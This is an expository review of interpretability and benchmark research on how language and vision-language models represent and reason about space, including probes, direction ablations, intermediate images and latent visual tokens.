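To find out whether a model represents a layout or gets by on associations between words, researchers train probes on its internal states. The simplest kind is linear. It takes the vector h from one layer, after the model has read a problem, and predicts a quantity y:

```
predicted y = w·h + b
```

The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the probe predicts well on one set of problems, then test it on another. Suppose a model is given the L's coordinates and the instruction to turn it. If the model has computed the foot's final position, (0, 1), and encodes it in a form a linear probe can read, one probe should return about 0 for the foot's horizontal position and another about 1 for its vertical position.

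Text-only models can hold a good deal of spatial information. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of the model's internal states recovered what was on each square. When the researchers changed those states to match a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of Llama 2. Neither result requires the model to represent space as a picture, because it could store the board as a list of labels and each place as a pair of coordinates.

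In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied layouts that a model has to work out from the problem itself. They tested two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, and limited each answer to one token, which ruled out written reasoning. The first set of problems gave relations between pairs of objects and asked about two objects that no statement linked directly. The second listed turns and asked which way someone was facing at the end. The third listed moves, rotations and reflections and asked for the final position.

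The instruction-trained version of Qwen answered 49%, 28% and 62% of these correctly in English. An and colleagues scored their probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. The best probe for relative position reached 0.37. They report 0.40 for final coordinates in one place and 0.25 in another. R² was about zero for the direction faced, and the model's answers were also close to chance. Even an R² of 0.40 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

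The model did use some of this information. When An and colleagues replaced the states in the middle layers with states that represented different positions, the model's answers about final coordinates shifted towards those positions. The same replacement had little effect in the last layers, where the probes also did worse. So the model seems to use the spatial information in its middle layers.

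They also removed the features that responded most to spatial content. This reduced accuracy on final coordinates by 14.5%, while removing other features made almost no difference. They report that accuracy on the direction faced fell more, by 29%, but this is hard to interpret because the model was already barely above chance and the probes had found nothing.

Other models also have trouble tracking which way someone is facing. *SpatialText* (2026) found that models could retrieve stated spatial facts and reason in a fixed frame of reference, but failed badly when they had to adopt a viewer's perspective. Sidhu and Hockenmaier describe GPT-4o turning right from facing −X and concluding that it faced +X instead of +Y, apparently because it had gone back to treating "right" as a fixed direction on the grid. *SpatialText* concludes that the models rely on statistical shortcuts and do not build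 an internal spatial model. That is plausible for the models that fail, but not all language models share this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro had perfect scores for navigating the grid and for locating objects from a viewer's position.

An and colleagues repeated their tests in Chinese and Arabic. Spatial information appeared at similar depths in all three languages, but the features that contributed most to the answers overlapped little across languages. We would expect more overlap if the models turned each problem into a common layout before solving it. The result is some evidence against a picture-like format that is independent of language, at least in models of this size.

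### Why readable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but the model may not use it. The probe has its own weights, trained to extract the information, and the model's later layers may not do the same calculation.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether someone following a set of walking instructions would end up ahead of the starting point or behind it. On Emu3, a unified model, the probe was right 90% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. Yet Emu3 answered only 12% to 18% of the original questions about the same walks correctly, so its errors were not simply due to missing information.

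Probes can also exploit the wording. In eight of the ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the probe for this endpoint worked best at the first layer they probed, which they describe as the embedding layer. The model has done hardly any computation by then, so the probe may have picked up something like how often "forward" and "backward" occurred rather than a position the model had worked out. Their probe for the distance from the start worked best in late layers, which makes it better evidence of a computed result, but it was less accurate.

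The same gap between the information a model represents and the information it uses appears when the input is a picture, and it affects what the backbone can learn from images. If linguistic representation generally replaces pictorial information early in the language model, as in the work by Tartaglini and colleagues (2025), most of the backbone gets little training on pictorial information, and image training helps less when the input is text.

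Other studies found that spatial detail lasts longer. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small vision-language model, and found that probes could read the same details of a diagram at the image's positions in the language model as in the encoder. At the positions of the question's words, information about which parts of the diagram were connected appeared only in the middle layers. *Sophon* (2026) found that directions could be read at the position where the model produces its answer, even in models that got the questions wrong.

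In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), the image vectors entering the language model encoded a surface's slant as a continuous quantity, but the models' answers clustered at certain values. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) had models copy coloured grids, a task close to Levental's squares. Their accuracy collapsed as the grids grew, though a probe on the encoder's output could still recover much of a 64 × 64 grid. This makes it less likely that the encoder loses the squares. But the probe was applied before the step that merges neighbouring patches, so that step could still lose the detail.

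These findings don't necessarily contradict Tartaglini and colleagues. A probe that detects "left" or "right" would work equally well whether the model represented the arrangement as a picture or as a statement. The model could turn an image's arrangement into something closer to a description early in processing, and the probe could then detect that description through to the end.

### Removing the direction that separates text from images

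Zhang and colleagues tested whether image-trained models depend on what they learned from images even when they read only text. They went beyond probes by removing something from the models' internal states and measuring the damage. Their method has three steps.

Zhang and colleagues first found a direction, v, that separates text from images. Chameleon-7B, a unified model from Meta, turns images into tokens and has a vector for every text token and every image token. They averaged the text vectors and the image vectors, subtracted the image average from the text average, and scaled the result to length 1 to get v. For models such as Qwen3-VL, which don't have image tokens of this kind, they averaged the internal states at text positions and at image positions separately for each layer.

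They then give the model a written problem and remove v from its internal states as it works:

```
h ← h − α(h·v)v
```

Here h·v measures how far the vector h extends along v, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h·v is 3. With α = 1 the result is (0, 4), which has no component along v and is otherwise unchanged. With α = 0.5 the result is (1.5, 4).

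Finally, they compare how much the removal hurts performance on spatial and non-spatial problems. In the navigation task, the model reads a list of steps and turns and decides whether they lead back to the start. In the control task, it evaluates Boolean expressions such as "not True or False". Neither task includes images, so the removal cannot hurt performance by hiding a picture from the model.

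Removing v after the sixth layer of Chameleon-7B lowered its accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised its accuracy on Boolean logic by 5.6 points.

Removing almost anything from a network can do damage, so Zhang and colleagues ran several controls. Removing any one of 101 random directions had a smaller effect than removing v. Removing v might still do more harm because it takes away a larger part of each vector, so they also scaled 20 random directions to remove the same amount. In that test, removing v lowered accuracy on navigation by 15.2 points more than on logic, while removing the random directions hurt logic slightly more on average. The effect also depended on the layer, since removing v after the 21st layer changed accuracy on navigation by less than a point.

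They also tried adding some of v back at the next layer. In that run, removing v lowered the score by 13.2 points, and adding some back recovered 8.0. But adding random directions recovered 6.8 points on average, so the recovery is weak evidence that v in particular matters. Strengthening v made Chameleon-7B worse at navigation.

The headline result has a more serious weakness. The navigation questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%, but Chameleon-7B scored only 42% even before the removal. It was not solving the task in any useful sense, and its drop to about 14% can't mean that it lost the ability and began guessing, because guessing would have raised its score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes partly reflect a shift in which answers the model gives, and they base their strongest claims on other tests.

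The best of those tests used Qwen3-VL-8B and written four-choice questions about what a scene looks like from another viewpoint. Removing v lowered the model's accuracy from 59% to 27% on the easier questions and from 69% to 26% on the harder ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model still gave a complete answer almost every time, so it had not just become incoherent. Removing random directions instead changed the scores by no more than four points. Removing v also lowered accuracy from 49% to 27% on perspective questions taken unchanged from Ramakrishnan and colleagues' benchmark.

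Removing v also lowered accuracy on written versions of mental rotation and paper folding. On easy rotation problems, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B dropped from 78% to 23%. Some of this loss occurred because many more responses never reached an answer, so the perspective questions are better evidence that the model needs v to get spatial answers right.

### Whether the direction comes from images

A model could depend on v without having learned it from pictures, so Zhang and colleagues removed the same directions from text-only models. Removing Chameleon-7B's v from LLaMA-7B lowered navigation accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 points when they removed it from the same layers of Chameleon-7B. They conclude that image training introduced the dependence in Chameleon.

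This comparison between Chameleon and LLaMA-7B is less informative than it looks. The two models have similar designs, but Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on text and images together, so they don't share learned weights. A direction that is meaningful in one model may have no meaning in the other, and LLaMA-7B could depend on a different direction that this test would miss.

The Qwen models provide a better comparison, and their results suggest the opposite. Removing the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B hurt spatial performance 18.5 points more than control performance. This backbone, which its developers document as trained only on text, therefore already depended on a similar direction. In the next generation, the removal hurt spatial performance more than control performance by about 34 points in the backbone and 30 points in the vision-language model. The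 backbone also lost about five points on everything, but the vision-language model did not.

Zhang and colleagues say that image training amplified and purified a scaffold that was already there. In the newer pair, the effect was no larger after image training, which supports "purified" better than "amplified". Their term for these representations, "vision-shaped", is also slightly misleading, because a direction that matters in a model never trained on images can't have come from vision. The direction may separate words for things and places from more abstract words, and image vectors may fall on the side of things and places when developers attach an encoder.

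If text already teaches a model most of what it needs to handle a described scene, training on images would only refine that ability. This would fit the small gains in the backbone comparisons.

### How spatial the direction is

Removing the direction v also lowers accuracy on a task that isn't spatial. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B stories in which someone repeatedly repaints named objects, and asked what colour an object was at the end. Removing v lowered accuracy from 100% to 79% with three changes of colour, and from 96% to 44% with 12, as large a loss as on most of the spatial tests. The model seems to need v to keep track of any long series of changes, but this can't fully explain the losses, because accuracy also fell sharply on the perspective questions, which describe a single unchanging scene.

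In the 32B version, v also mattered for remembering what things look like. The model answered questions about a text that described objects' colours and materials but no spatial relations. Removing v cut its accuracy from 100% to 29%, whereas the 8B version's accuracy fell only to 96%. In psychologists' terms for people, the larger model's v is involved in object imagery at least as much as in spatial imagery. But the division between the two was one of the clearest findings from studies of brain damage, so a single direction that serves both is unlikely to correspond to either.

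Results also varied between models and between tests of the same model. Removing v hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the navigation task that had produced the main result for Chameleon. For Qwen3-VL-32B, removing v raised the navigation score by 39 points in one set-up and lowered it by 13 in another. For BAGEL, another unified model, removing v lowered the score on a school mathematics test by 54 points, so the damage to that model was not limited to spatial tasks.

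Chameleon-30B at first seemed to be an exception. Seven ways of finding and removing a text-image direction had no selective effect on it. The removal worked only when Zhang and colleagues recomputed v by passing images through the model's own image tokeniser alongside text. Navigation then fell by 33.6 points and Boolean logic by 0.4. This correction is reasonable, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of direction, so a null result may mean only that the researchers removed the wrong one.

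Even where the effect is clear, v is unlikely to hold a picture. It contributes one number for each token, and the tokens follow the order of the words, not the arrangement of the places they describe. Zhang and colleagues computed v for the Qwen3-VL models from images of random coloured pixels, and photographs gave almost the same direction at the layer that mattered most. So v reflects what image vectors have in common regardless of what the image shows, and it carries no particular layout. It also poorly predicts where the walker in a navigation problem ends up. Later layers may use v as a marker for how to treat a word, while other parts of the word's vector hold the positions.

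Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments do not show whether a model builds an image-like scene. They did not look for the map-like arrangement of positions that would be evidence of one. A model that reasoned entirely in propositions could still depend on v, if v helped it recognise which words are about space.

### Reading images and generating them

The unified models BAGEL and Janus-Pro use separate routes for reading and generating images, with a shared backbone. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compute a separate direction v for each route and compare the effects on written problems. In BAGEL, removing the generation route's direction hurt performance on spatial problems 16.8 points more than on controls. Removing the reading route's direction did not hurt spatial problems more than controls, although probes could read spatial information in that route. Zhang and colleagues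 suggest that learning to generate images compresses spatial structure into a form that the backbone can use more directly.

Learning to generate images may help a model reason about space in text more than learning to read them does, because a model has to decide where everything goes to draw a scene but not to describe one. This would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that learning to draw character grids improved answers to written questions, while learning to read them did not. But the evidence is weak. In one BAGEL run, removing the generation direction reduced accuracy on navigation from 58% to 4%, but average accuracy on the control tasks also fell, from 78% to 44%. In a broader test of Janus-Pro, removing the generation direction lowered navigation accuracy by 28.7 points, and removing the reading direction lowered it by nearly as much, 24.0 points. Reading and generation also use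 different encoders, so the contrast between them in BAGEL may have little to do with generation. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without image generation and test both on text.

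## Drawing or generating images while reasoning

Someone turning the L on paper can sketch it partway through and look at the sketch. For a language model, the experimenter can supply an intermediate image, a tool can draw one when the model calls it, or a unified model can generate its own. Supplied images are correct, so they test only whether the model can read a picture and use what it shows. With a tool, the model also has to specify what to draw. A model that generates its own images has to draw them accurately as well. o3's ratings on the umbrella puzzles fell when it had to generate an image at each step.

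### Images supplied by the experimenter

*When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIRA, a benchmark of 546 picture problems that people would normally solve by sketching. In one, the model sees two sets of points and has to count the red dots where their convex hulls overlap. (A convex hull is the outline a rubber band would form around the points.) The researchers also prepared 936 correct intermediate images, such as a picture with both hulls drawn in. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

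| Model | Direct answer | Text reasoning | Text reasoning with correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.5 | 17.2 | 25.9 |
| o3 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9 | 13.8 | 18.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 12.2 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.1 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| BAGEL | 7.5 | 4.7 | 8.8 |

All of these models did best with the images, but the benefit depended heavily on the kind of problem. Across the 15 commercial models, the images raised the average score from 20.7% to 40.0% on physics problems, but only from 9.1% to 10.5% on abstract puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on problems about how objects change fell from 17.0% to 10.1% with the images.

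The images also contained part of the solution. Most of the work in the convex hull problem is finding the hulls, and the supplied image shows them. The gain may therefore come from information that a written list of the hulls' corners would also provide. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving models detailed written instructions for each kind of task, which raised the commercial models' average by 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the images. But the instructions only described a method, while the images showed the results of applying it to the specific problem.

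Despite the gain, GPT-5 still failed nearly three quarters of the problems when given correct pictures, so bad drawing can't have been the only cause of its failures. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may interpret the pictures better.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, compared extra pictures with other kinds of help. In their benchmark, MindCube, a model gets a few views of a scene and must answer questions about things outside the current view, such as what is behind the viewer. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on 1,050 of the questions without training it on the task. Guessing would score about 32% on the full benchmark.

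| What the model worked from | How it answered | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original views | Directly | 37.8 |
| Original views and one in-between view | Directly | 37.9 |
| Original views and two in-between views | Directly | 37.8 |
| Correct map instead of the views | Directly | 32.0 |
| Original views | With written reasoning | 40.5 |
| Original views | By writing its own map, then reasoning | 41.3 |
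| Correct map instead of the views | With written reasoning | 41.4 |

The maps give the positions of objects as seen from above. Qwen2.5-VL produces only text, so its maps were written descriptions, much like the coordinates of the L. Extra pictures made no difference to its score, and a correct map helped only if the model also reasoned in writing.

The model's own maps matched the true arrangement only 7.4% of the time, but it did about as well with them as with a correct map, so it can't have been reading most of its answers off them. GPT-4's character grids were also usually wrong and still seemed to help. The averages also combine gains and losses. Writing a map and reasoning about it raised the first model's score from 45.2% to 58.4% on scenes that the camera had circled, but lowered it from 34.0% to 25.0% on scenes viewed by turning on the spot.

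Wang and colleagues then trained the model to write a map and reason from it, which raised its accuracy to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised it further to 61.3%. They attribute 5.1 points to combining the map with reasoning, which suggests that most of the improvement came from practising on the questions.

### Images drawn on command

In Yan, Yan and colleagues' *See2Think* (2026), the models chose what to draw. The benchmark has 1,200 problems, split evenly among 12 categories. Six categories use diagrams, as in geometry and physics, two use computer-generated 3D scenes, and four use real-world or robot scenes. To remove problems that a model could solve from words alone, the researchers had one model describe each picture and another try five times to answer from the description. They dropped any problem the second model solved at least three times.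 If anything, this selection should favour drawing.

Each model worked under four conditions. In the text condition, it reasoned in words about the original picture. In the planning condition, it also specified visual actions, such as highlighting an object or drawing a line between two points, but they were not carried out. In the drawing condition, an image editor carried out each action and returned the altered picture. In the corrupted condition, the editor returned a natural-looking picture with something important changed, and the model was not warned. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

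| Model | Text | Planned actions | Drawn actions | Corrupted drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Drawing did not help overall. Only o3 scored higher with drawings than with text, by three problems out of 1,200. With drawings, its score rose from 63% to 75% on questions about whether events in a scene were physically plausible, but fell from 35% to 24% on geometry.

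GPT-5.5 lost the most on diagrams. Its geometry score was 81% with text, 60% with planned actions and 46% with drawings, so 21 of the 35 points were lost without any drawing. The text prompt asked for a complete solution, whereas the other prompts asked for one step at a time and for actions with coordinates, which may have disrupted reasoning that already worked. The ordinary drawings clearly weren't helping, since GPT-5.5 scored higher with corrupted ones (55%), though with only 100 problems that difference could be due to chance.

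Results on the 3D scenes show that a model can depend on a picture without gaining from it. The four models averaged 63.4% accuracy with text, 64.9% with planned actions, 63.6% with drawings and 50.0% with corrupted drawings. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 77.5% with either text or drawings, but 64.5% with corrupted drawings.

Suppose a model has to count the objects to the left of a red cube. It finds the cube in the original picture and has the editor mark it. If the editor marks the right cube, the new picture only repeats what the model had already found, and the answer stays the same. If the editor marks a different object and the model relies on the mark, it counts from the wrong place. A wrong drawing can therefore hurt the answer much more than a correct one helps. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, corrupted markers changed o3's count from 2 to 5.

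On 3D problems, corrupting the returned picture lowered accuracy by 15.5 points when the model's reasoning had clearly used the picture, compared with 3.5 points when the reasoning had ignored it. This is more evidence that the models were reading the drawings.

Some of the corrupted drawings were not corrupted as intended. People inspected 120 of them and found that 68 (57%) met every criterion at least partly, including that the change was relevant to the problem and misleading. On those 68 problems, accuracy fell from 42.6% with ordinary drawings to 33.8% with corrupted ones, a difference of six problems. The full results may therefore understate how much the models depended on the drawings.

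### Faithful drawing as the bottleneck

To find where the process failed, Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade one key drawing from each attempt. It gave separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether the requested action was relevant, whether it was carried out faithfully in the drawing, and whether the tested model then used the drawing.

The four models averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 for relevance, so they nearly always asked for something sensible. They averaged between 0.69 and 0.87 for using the result. Faithfulness was the weakest stage, averaging between 0.59 and 0.63. In a typical failure, the model asked for a mark on one object and got it on another. The grades are approximate, since of two people who reviewed 240 attempts, one fully agreed with the faithfulness grades only 84% of the time and the other only 57%.

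The results give little support for the idea that faithful drawing is the bottleneck and that better drawings would have raised the scores. On the 3D scenes, adding a completely unfaithful drawing to the plan turned 6.4% of answers from wrong to right and 15.7% from right to wrong. With fully faithful drawings, the figures were 8.5% and 8.2%, so they avoided the net loss but brought almost no net gain. On diagrams, even fully faithful drawings did slightly more harm than good.

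This makes sense because the editor, unlike the people who made MIRA's images, didn't know the answer. It only carried out the model's instructions, so a faithful drawing could contain little that the model had not already worked out. A crop or close-up might still reveal detail the model had missed, and a line might make a relation easier to see, but these benefits evidently didn't outweigh the drawbacks on average.

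### A tool that turns the figure

The rotation tool in Hayashi and Hirata's experiment computes the new view exactly, so it gives the model information the model has not worked out itself. GPT-5.2 still gained little from it. On a test of only 40 problems, the model solved 20 without the tool and 20 to 25 with it. Guessing among the three options would give about 13 correct answers. The tool may have a small real benefit, since none of the ten runs with it scored lower than the model did without it.

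People scored about 79% in an earlier study of this benchmark, though perhaps not on exactly the same problems. That study also reported a score of 36.25% for one model, which isn't possible in a single run of 40 problems. GPT-5.2 scored higher than people only with the reset that aligned matching objects. With that reset, it scored between 85% and 97.5%, depending on the prompt.

The newer GPT-5.4 did no better with the tool, scoring between 45% and 52% in three runs. Gemini 3 Pro had not finished the test after 12 hours. These results predate models such as GPT-6 Astra, which has come much closer to human scores on other tests of 3D reasoning.

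Hayashi and Hirata tried to make the task easier by telling GPT-5.2 to request up to 20 snapshots covering a full turn of the object and look for one that matched. The model scored 52.5% in a single run. The snapshots did not always include the exact view it needed, but it also tended to abandon the search and describe the figures in words, such as "a 2x2 top plate with one extra cube below". It used the tool to inspect objects from several sides, but never confirmed a match by turning one object until it lined up with another.

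A simpler test helps explain why. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of the same object, the second turned by 15 degrees, and asked which way it had turned. The model got one of six directions right. When the object had tilted down, it answered "up" because the top was visible. A model that can't tell how an object turned between two pictures can't reliably choose the next turn. So when the task was only to turn one figure until it matched another, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 14 of 80 cases, even with the tool and up to 12 steps.

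VGGT, a specialised network that estimates camera positions from images, found the right rotation in 41 of the same 80 cases. Like a language model, it is a transformer, so Hayashi and Hirata reasonably attribute the difference to training rather than network design. Later general-purpose models still have this weakness. In Cao and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra Pro rarely found the view in which an object had turned, although it had no rotation tool.

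### Training models to generate the missing view

Hayashi and Hirata also asked four image-generating models to turn an object by 30 degrees, and all four returned the original picture unchanged. Models that can't draw the next view will gain little from trying, so several groups have trained unified models to generate the views a problem requires.

Bigverdi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, trained BAGEL separately on three tasks:

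- In perspective taking, the model sees a room with a marked spot and says, for example, whether a chair would be on the left or right after moving there and turning. The intermediate image is the view from that spot.
- In path tracing, it sees a map with a path and says what a walker would see on one side at the midpoint. The intermediate image is the view to that side.
- In counting, it sees several views of a room and has to count objects without counting any twice. The intermediate image shows the room from above.

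The researchers compared training on images of an unseen view with training on written descriptions of that view and training on answers alone. GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions from the simulator's data. The researchers also trained a version of BAGEL on a mix of examples with images and examples with only answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Perspective | Perspective, new simulator | Path | Path, real buildings | Counting |
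|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 62.7 | 29.9 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| Answers only | 97.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 63.9 |
| Descriptions and answers | 83.1 | 70.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 | 62.3 |
| Images and answers | 96.8 | 87.0 | 49.0 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| Mixture | 97.8 | 87.7 | 66.7 | 58.6 | 62.3 |

Most of the improvement came from training on answers. Images added five points on perspective questions from a new simulator and about three on paths through real buildings, but lowered the score on the simulated paths by almost 17 points. The mixture avoided that loss and kept the gains on unfamiliar scenes. These scores slightly favour the models trained with an intermediate step, because Bigverdi and colleagues report the better of each model's results with and without the step.

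Training on written descriptions did worse than training on answers alone in every column. This is some of the best evidence that pictures suit these problems better than words, since the pictures and the descriptions conveyed the same unseen view. The result still depends on how good the descriptions were, and a list of coordinates might have done better than prose.

The models often did not need to generate an image at test time. On perspective questions, the image-trained model scored 96.8% whether it generated one or answered directly. On one version of path tracing, it scored 50.4% with a generated image and 61.1% without. Supplying the true image raised the score to 86.7%, so the model could use a correct view but often generated a wrong one. However, the true view nearly reveals the answer, because it shows what is visible on the side in question. For counting, the paper gives both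 63.1% and 67.3% as the score with generated images, compared with 62.3% without them. If the lower figure is correct, image training was no better than training on answers.

Learning to generate a view may therefore help a model even if it no longer generates one when it answers, just as practice at drawing character grids helped in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Bigverdi and colleagues suggest that this training strengthens the model's internal representation of space, but they did not examine its internal states. The training may instead help because a detailed image teaches the model more about each scene than a one-word answer does.

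### ThinkMorph and its successor

*ThinkMorph* (2025) trained BAGEL on about 24,000 examples that mixed written reasoning with images. It reports that this approach outperformed reasoning in text alone or in images alone by 5.33%. Its successor, *ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), aims to reduce the work of designing such examples for every new task. It first trained BAGEL on about 271,000 damaged or altered images, including some that had lost their colour, were upside down or were cut into shuffled pieces. The model learned to describe the image, generate the restored version and describe the result, without any instruction. It then trained on about 180,000 questions with intermediate images, such as panoramas and views from above.

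The full procedure raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 11.3 points over untrained BAGEL reasoning in text, which often failed to reach an answer on the hardest spatial benchmarks. The average gain over untrained BAGEL answering directly was 9.1 points, and the untrained model scored higher on four of the 12 benchmarks, though by more than a point on only one.

On the four benchmarks that require a model to work out unseen parts of a scene, the gains come mostly from MindCube, where accuracy rose from 34.7% with direct answers to 60.4%. MindCube shares a source or task type with the training questions. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain over direct answers was less than a point.

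MindCube also allows a rough comparison between generated pictures and written maps. The smaller Qwen model that Wang and colleagues trained to write maps in text reached 61.3% on their subset of the questions. Gu and colleagues' model reached 60.4% in the main test and 66.6% in a run focused on spatial tasks. The models and training data differ too much to show which method is better, but the results don't suggest that generated pictures have a large advantage.

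Practice at restoring damaged images seems to help. Models that had this practice before training on questions scored 6.5 points higher on average across three benchmarks than models given the same amount of question training without it. They also received more training overall, which may account for part of the difference. Mixing the damaged images in with the questions worked less well than using them first.

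Gu and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the generated images. They gave the trained model 150 test problems eight times each and let it decide whether to generate an image. On problems that it attempted both ways, it was right 31.3% of the time with an image and 18.5% without. The difference can't be because the model generated images only for easy problems, since these were attempts at the same problems. But the model had learned to reason with images, so an attempt without one may already have gone wrong for another reason.

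Errors in the images often accompanied errors in the answers. In one case, the model joined its views into a panorama that left out a desk and showed a sofa twice, then gave the wrong direction. Answers were wrong in 67.8% of attempts with a seriously defective image, compared with 47.4% of attempts without one. This is consistent with the model relying on its images, but harder problems could also produce both bad images and wrong answers.

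Untrained BAGEL could not use even correct images. On 500 spatial questions, it scored 47.4% when it reasoned in text, 41.2% when it had to generate an image, and 42.0% when researchers replaced that image with the correct one. Better drawings alone would barely have improved its score, because it first had to learn how to use them.

### Making the answer depend on the image

A more direct test is to let a model generate an image, then hide the image before the model answers. Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) did this in *How and What to Imagine?* with a version of BAGEL they had trained on 7,921 questions about simulated rooms. Each question came with two overlapping views, and the model learned to join them into a panorama before answering. Hiding the panorama barely changed the model's accuracy.

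The model had learned to generate panoramas and to answer questions, but it hardly used the panoramas to answer the questions. Ordinary training allows this because it rewards a good panorama and a correct answer separately. The two original views contain the information needed for the answer, so the model can answer correctly without using the panorama.

To change this, Yang and colleagues used a training method they call View Dropout, which hid a rectangle covering half of one original view while the model answered. The model could still use both complete views to generate the panorama, so information about the hidden region could reach the answer only through the panorama. They introduced the restriction gradually because applying it from the start caused learning to collapse. After this training, hiding the panorama lowered accuracy more than before on three of the four real-world benchmarks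 where they tried it.

The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks of real scenes, which differ from the simulated rooms used in training.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3 |
| Answers only | 35.1 |
| Written reasoning | 32.7 |
| Panoramas | 37.6 |
| Panoramas with View Dropout | 40.0 |

View Dropout added 2.4 points to ordinary panorama training, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 4.7. It added less than a point with each of two other kinds of intermediate image, one showing the room from a high corner and the other marking matching objects in the two views.

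The average advantage over training on answers alone depends mostly on one benchmark, BLINK, where accuracy was 62.4% with panoramas and View Dropout and 45.1% with answers only. Without BLINK, the advantage is a little under two points. On MindCube, the answer-trained model did better, scoring 41.1% to 34.1%. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with SenseNova-U1, another unified model, they excluded BLINK because the answer-trained version gave the same answer every time. On the remaining benchmarks, panoramas with View Dropout led by half a point.

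They also measured how much of its visual attention the model gave to the generated panorama while answering. The share was 63.6% after ordinary training, when hiding the panorama made little difference, and 65.2% with View Dropout. Even untrained BAGEL gave 55.3% of its visual attention to an image that the researchers had forced it to generate. Evidently, a model can give much of its attention to a picture that its answer doesn't depend on.

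The quality of generated panoramas also limits how much they help. Yang and colleagues showed a larger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, true or generated panoramas together with the original views. The model answered 56.7% of 720 questions correctly from the views alone. True panoramas raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, but generated ones did not change overall accuracy. The generated panoramas helped with questions about direction and hurt on questions about identifying an object visible in both views.

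The generated panoramas closely resembled the true ones by a standard measure of overall appearance. That measure is not designed to detect small errors in the position of a chair or the depth of a room, which could be enough to make an answer wrong. As with MIRA's images, the true panoramas may also have helped partly by showing things the model could not have inferred.

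## Image-like tokens inside the model's reasoning

A model that generates a panorama has to place every chair, even if the question concerns only one. Some methods avoid this by not generating a picture. Partway through its reasoning, the model stops producing words and outputs a short series of vectors called **latent visual tokens**, which are trained to resemble those an image encoder produces. For the L, these tokens might carry the information an encoder would extract from a drawing of the L on its side, even though no drawing is made.

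The model produces image-like tokens by feeding its final state at each position back in as input, without first turning it into a text token. A text token is only one choice from a fixed vocabulary, so in principle the state can carry spatial detail that a sentence would lose.

### How LVR learns to produce them

LVR, short for Latent Visual Reasoning, is one of the best-known methods. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, describe its two training stages. Suppose that a question asks about a bag on a distant bench, and the training data marks the region of the photograph that contains the bench. The encoder turns the photograph into vectors, and LVR takes those that cover the marked region as targets v₁, v₂ and so on. The model reads the photograph and the question, and a marker opens the latent span. At each position, the model receives the targets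 so far and has to produce a state z that matches the next one. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

```
loss = (1/T) Σ ‖z_t − v_t‖²
```

T is the number of targets. The model also learns to write the correct answer after the span.

The second stage has no targets. The model generates its own vectors, feeds each one into the next step and then writes an answer. It makes several attempts at each question, and reinforcement learning favours those with correct, properly formatted answers. This stage adjusts only how the model writes text and treats the vectors as fixed, so the reward does not directly teach it to produce better vectors.

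Monet, a related system, takes its targets from the internal states of a teacher model that also receives a close-up of the relevant region. Its developers reported 83.3% on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details and relative positions in high-resolution photographs. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Monet builds on. Monet's gain of about seven points over that model depends on the testing procedure. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) reports 79.6% for the same base model, 79.1% for Monet and 81.2% for LVR.

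### Replacing the vectors

If the model uses visual evidence in the vectors, replacing them with something meaningless should lower its accuracy. Li and colleagues overwrote all of Monet's latent tokens with the same vector on every question. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V*, a difference of one question, and fell by one point or less on two larger benchmarks.

They also tested Mirage, an earlier system, on planning routes around obstacles. Its final version scored 77.0% with its own vectors, 77.2% with a constant vector and 76.2% with random noise. Only vectors close to zero lowered the score sharply, to 35.5%, and with those the model started repeating itself.

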